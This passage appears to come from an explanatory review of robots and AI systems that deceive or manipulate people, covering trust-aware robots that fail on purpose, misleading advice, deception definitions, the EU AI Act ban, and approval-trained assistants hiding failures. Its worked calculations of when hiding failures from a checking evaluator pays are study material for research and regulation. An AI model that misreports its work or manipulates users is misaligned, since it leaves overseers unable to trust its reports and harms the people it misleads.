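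These results show that the order matters, but they are weaker evidence that trust is the reason. The way reported trust changed over time did not differ significantly between the two conditions, which Chen and colleagues attribute partly to early successes counting for more. The model with trust also fitted people's choices only about 3 log-likelihood points better than a model without it. If the researchers scored both models on the same data they fitted them to, a common correction is to subtract one point for each extra parameter. The trust model has at least three extra parameters, so this correction would remove most of its advantage.

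The deliberate failures come from a separate calculation in which the robot would drop the glass nine times in ten. The robot begins with the can to find out how much the person trusts it. If the person takes the can, the robot goes on to the glass without failing on purpose. If the person lets it continue, the robot drops the bottles on purpose to make the person more likely to take the glass.

A hand calculation shows when this is worthwhile. Letting the robot try the glass yields 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8 points on average. Chen and colleagues lowered the reward for a bottle to 0.3 for this calculation, so dropping three bottles gives up at most 0.9 points. The failures are worthwhile if they raise the chance that the person takes the glass by more than about 12 percentage points. With the original reward of 1 per bottle, they would have to raise it by 38 percentage points.

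In 10,000 simulated runs of each strategy, this robot averaged −1.36 points and a robot that maximised trust averaged −1.65. The difference is statistically significant (p < 0.001) but small, at about 0.06 standard deviations, and almost any difference becomes significant with enough simulated runs. The comparison does not show how much the deliberate failures contributed, because it leaves out a robot that maximises the score but never fails on purpose. No participant interacted with a robot that failed deliberately.

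The strategy helps the person by the three tests, since the person shares the score. Their belief becomes more accurate about the glass but less accurate about the bottles, which the robot can lift without trouble. The model uses a single number for trust, so it cannot represent this difference. Whether people would accept the strategy probably depends on the alternatives. Chen and colleagues note that their robot arm could not speak, but a label saying "may drop glasses" would give the same warning and leave the bottles on the table.

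### Advice that the robot wants people to reject

Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated a less benign case. A robot scans 15 sites for threats and advises a person whether to put on heavy protective gear before entering each. The person's trust, t, is a number from 0 to 1 that equals the probability that they follow the advice. Otherwise, a "disuse" person relies on their own judgement, and a "reverse psychology" person does the opposite of what the robot advised.

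A robot that knows it faces a reverse-psychology person can get the action it wants with probability t, the person's level of trust, by giving good advice, or with probability 1 − t by giving bad advice. Medium trust is therefore worst for the robot, and very low trust is as useful as very high trust. Bad advice also lowers trust, which makes the next bad advice more effective.

In the model, t is α/(α + β). Good advice adds 10 to α, and bad advice adds 20 to β because failures affect trust more than successes do. If α and β both start at 50, one piece of good advice raises t to 0.55, while one piece of bad advice lowers it to 0.42. The bad advice gives the robot a 58 per cent chance of getting its way next time, so it can get its way faster by losing the person's trust than by gaining it.

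Both players here want to finish quickly without injury. In the earlier games with shared rewards, the robot gained nothing from a false belief because the person made good use of what they knew. A reverse-psychology person responds to low trust according to a fixed rule, so a false belief about the robot's accuracy can improve the result for both.

To discourage this, Guo and colleagues added a trust-seeking reward, which the robot receives whenever its advice turns out to be right. The reward is λ(k) = 80/(1 + e^(0.5k)) at site k, which falls from about 30 at the first site to 0.04 at the last. For comparison, a wrong decision about the gear loses 44 to 49 points. With the added reward, the robot gave honest advice in most situations, but at the last site it still misled people who distrusted it.

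The table shows the average mission score over 10,000 runs when the robot's sensors were accurate and trust started at 0.33, with final trust in brackets. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Robot assumes | Person actually follows | Mission reward only | With trust-seeking reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse psychology | Reverse psychology | −768 (0.22) | −833 (0.35) |
| Reverse psychology | Disuse | −809 (0.22) | −763 (0.35) |
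| Disuse | Reverse psychology | −878 (0.48) | −877 (0.48) |
| Disuse | Disuse | −711 (0.48) | −713 (0.48) |

Honesty lowered the team's score by 65 points when the robot was right about reverse psychology, while the bonus prevented a loss of 46 points when it was wrong. Without the bonus, a robot that doesn't know which kind of person it faces should assume reverse psychology only if more than about 47 per cent of distrustful people behave that way. Guo and colleagues cite psychological research showing that reverse psychology exists among people, but they did not test how common it is with robots. When trust started at 0.67, the bonus changed the score by no more than about 3 points if the person followed reverse psychology, and it improved the score if they did not.

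The disuse model removes the problem without any bonus, so the manipulation in this simulation came from the human model. A robot that expects people to fall back on their own judgement gains nothing from their distrust, as long as its information is better than theirs.

### Deception and manipulation

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, use a definition of deception from earlier work by Ward and others. Agent S deceives agent T about a proposition if

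- S intentionally causes T's decision,
- T believes the proposition and it is false, and
- S does not believe it.

The definition refers only to behaviour. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition was true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that the proposition was false. An agent intends an outcome if it would have been willing to act differently if the outcome had been certain whatever it did.

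The plate robot meets all three conditions for the proposition that its θ_r is above 1/3. It brings one plate in the first round to change what the person does, so the effect is intentional. If the person were certain to carry the plates in the second round, the robot would bring two in the first and get 3.2 instead of 2.8. The person carries two plates as though θ_r were above 1/3, and would have left them to the robot had they known it was 0.2. The robot does not believe the proposition, because it knows the true value and acts on it.

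Under the uniform prior, a fully rational person also counts as deceived, because they carry two plates on a false assumption, although their belief is only imprecise in Kartik and colleagues' sense. Sahbane and colleagues give a similar example. A signaller is strong nine times in ten and always defends its position, even when weak. The other player knows this and rationally decides not to attack, but still counts as deceived when the signaller is weak. The definition therefore includes bluffs that the other player has already allowed for.

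In the pendulum study, the researchers did not test whether participants would have pressed the keys just as often if they had known that the robot wanted the pole upright. If they would have, their ratings were wrong but they were not deceived under this definition.

There is less agreement about manipulation. Carroll and colleagues find no consensus definition and describe four features that existing definitions use:

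| Feature | Meaning | Plate robot with a trusting person |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Influencing the person increases the system's reward | Yes, 2.8 instead of 2.4 |
| Intent | The system reasons or plans about how its behaviour serves an objective | Yes, it plans over the person's belief |
| Covertness | The person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them | Yes, by the definition of a trusting person |
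| Harm | The person would have been better off without the action | Yes, compared with a conservative robot |

The table-pushing robot has the first three features but lacks the fourth. Carroll and colleagues point out that some apparent manipulation is not clearly harmful, and that measuring harm requires a judgement about what would have happened otherwise. In the plate task, the harm can be 2 points or none, depending on that judgement.

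Covertness is also an imperfect sign of manipulation. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) gives the example of guilt trips, which can be manipulative even when the target recognizes them. A robot that sighed every time it lifted a plate could guilt-trip its user in this way. Asking people whether they noticed an influence may itself prompt them to say yes.

### The European ban

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" if those techniques aim to materially distort someone's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and this must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to others. The ban covers selling such a system, putting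 it into service and using it.

According to *Prohibited practices*, an overview by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, the ban has applied since 2 February 2025 and covers only systems that meet every condition. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain the conditions in detail. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

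The plate robot could meet most of the conditions if a company sold it in the EU. The European Commission describes deceptive techniques as presenting false or misleading information. A single plate is not a statement, but the Commission also notes that under consumer law a trader can mislead people even with accurate information, through the way it is presented. The person then carries plates they would otherwise have left to the robot. A court might still find this too minor to count as a material distortion.

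The ban would not cover the robot because the harm it causes is not significant. The Commission gives bruises and temporary discomfort as examples of physical harm that is not significant, and carrying two plates does less harm than that. The ban could apply in a care home, where the same strategy might lead a frail resident to lift something heavy, because the Commission takes vulnerability and cumulative effects into account.

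Good intentions would not protect the designers much. Losey and Sadigh stress that misleading actions emerge from the robot's planning without anyone programming them. But the ban also covers unintended effects, and the Commission accepts that a system can pursue a manipulative objective of its own. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests several ways to attribute intention to an AI system, including the designers' intention, the product's purpose and its foreseeable effects. Anyone who builds a robot whose planning assumes that a person trusts it can foresee that it may mislead that person.

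*Recital 29* of the EU AI Act states that the ban should not affect lawful medical practices, including physical rehabilitation, that follow medical standards, "for example explicit consent" of the patient. This resembles the third test. A robot that unbalances a patient's exercise could therefore be lawful if the patient had agreed to it. Outside medicine, the Commission gives the example of a wellbeing chatbot that pushes users to exercise excessively without rest or water. The ban would cover it even if its provider only wanted to make people healthier.

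### Assistants that learn from approval

The robots above all have an explicit human model, but a chatbot trained on human ratings can learn to exploit people's inferences without one. Carroll and colleagues explain that any system optimised for approval, clicks or viewing time may learn to manipulate people because doing so increases its score. For example, a video service might draw people into a long series because they keep watching to justify the time they have already spent.

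Suppose an assistant completes 70 per cent of its tasks and can either admit that it failed the other 30 per cent or report them as successes. An evaluator who sees only the reports approves all the tasks reported as successes, and only those. The assistant gets approval 70 per cent of the time if it admits its failures and every time if it hides them. Training on this approval therefore favours hiding failures, even if no part of the system represents what the evaluator believes.

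Like a trusting person, the evaluator interprets a clean report as if it came from an assistant that was not trying to influence them. If they knew that the assistant hid every failure, they would learn nothing from a clean report and would put the chance of success at 70 per cent. This is the same pooling as in the plate task.

An evaluator can deter an assistant from hiding failures by checking some of its reports. Let q be the share of reports that the evaluator checks, c the penalty for a hidden failure that they find, and 1 the reward for approval. Hiding a failure is worth (1 − q) − qc on average and admitting it is worth 0, so the assistant does better by hiding it if q is below 1/(1 + c). The evaluator has to check half of all reports if the penalty is 1, but only a fifth if it is 4. This assumes that every check finds the failure, which becomes less likely as the assistant gets better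 at hiding it.

The planning robot and the trained assistant both have an incentive, but they differ on intent, Carroll and colleagues' second feature. The robot's intent is easy to establish because its program computes how the person's belief will change. To find intent in a trained assistant, researchers would have to show that it systematically adapts its behaviour to keep its influence. Carroll and colleagues add that an incentive is more likely to matter if the system can influence people easily, or if training rewards it over a long period.

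According to the European Commission's guidelines, a system may learn manipulative techniques because its training data contain them or because it can "game" human feedback. The ban can apply even if the provider did not intend this, but incidental manipulation is exempt if the provider has taken suitable precautions.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) cites an experiment by Shen and colleagues in which chatbots pursuing hidden incentives measurably changed users' beliefs in the short term during everyday conversations about advice. The experiment shows that chatbots with hidden aims can change what people believe, but not that training on approval gives them such aims. A chatbot that changes a user's belief also doesn't necessarily fail the second test, because the new belief may be more accurate.

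### Comparing the remedies

**A penalty on false beliefs.** Suppose the plate robot used Li and colleagues' belief-error term, losing ρ₂ times the squared error in the person's estimate after the first round. Under the uniform prior, the squared error is about 0.218 if the robot brings one plate and 0.001 if it brings two. Holding back one plate gains the robot 0.4, so it becomes honest when ρ₂ is above about 1.8. Under the Boltzmann prior, the errors are smaller and ρ₂ has to be about 10. A weight that works for one person may therefore be too small for another, and the robot can calculate the penalty only if it correctly predicts the person's belief.

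Sahbane and colleagues test path-specific objectives, a method that removes an agent's incentive to influence another player by training it as though its actions could not affect that player's decision. In the plate task, a robot that ignores its influence brings two plates. But the method also prevents helpful influence. In one of their games, an agent can earn points only by telling another player which of three numbers to bet on, and one time in ten it would gain more by lying. An agent trained with path-specific objectives learned nothing useful in this game.

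Sahbane and colleagues' alternative, shielding, starts from a strategy known to be safe and accepts a better one only if it passes a check for deception. The shielded agent learned to report the number honestly. In table-pushing, a shield might allow the pull if it left the person with no false belief. However, the check tries every possible situation and requires knowing the other player's strategy, and they tested it only on two single-step games.

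Telling people that a robot may be trying to influence them makes a trusting person more like a rational one. But in the plate task, even a rational person carries two plates under the uniform prior. Disclosing the objective is more useful than a general warning, because telling people that θ_r is 0.2 would protect them under either prior if they believed it.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* examines whether a chatbot interface that discloses manipulation during the conversation can reduce how much people's beliefs change. According to Recital 29 of the EU AI Act, awareness is an incomplete defence because people may be unable to resist a manipulative technique even when they know about it.

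A designer could set a floor on the person's reward and let the robot maximise its own reward as long as the person gets at least that much. In the plate task, a floor of 4 forces the robot to carry everything. A floor of 2, which is what the person would get alone, permits the deception. With a floor of 3, the robot's best plan is for each player to bring two plates in one round, which gives the robot 3.2 and the person 3.

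Both numbers are higher than under the deception, which gives the robot 2.8 and the person 2, so an agreement to take turns would have served both players better. A robot that plans around a trusting person does not reach this outcome, because once it has brought two plates, the person expects it to carry the rest as well. A floor still depends on the robot's predictions, and the robot has to know θ_h to calculate what the person gets.

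**The conservative strategy as a default.** A conservative robot never acts in order to change a person's beliefs, so it needs no penalty or check for deception. But it gives up the benefit that both players got from the pull in table-pushing, where the person began seriously mistaken about the robot. A designer could recover some of that benefit by having the robot state its objective at the start, and by letting people switch on other kinds of influence for a stated purpose. For example, a patient might agree to let a robot sometimes work against them for a set number of sessions, while a therapist checks whether the arm improves.
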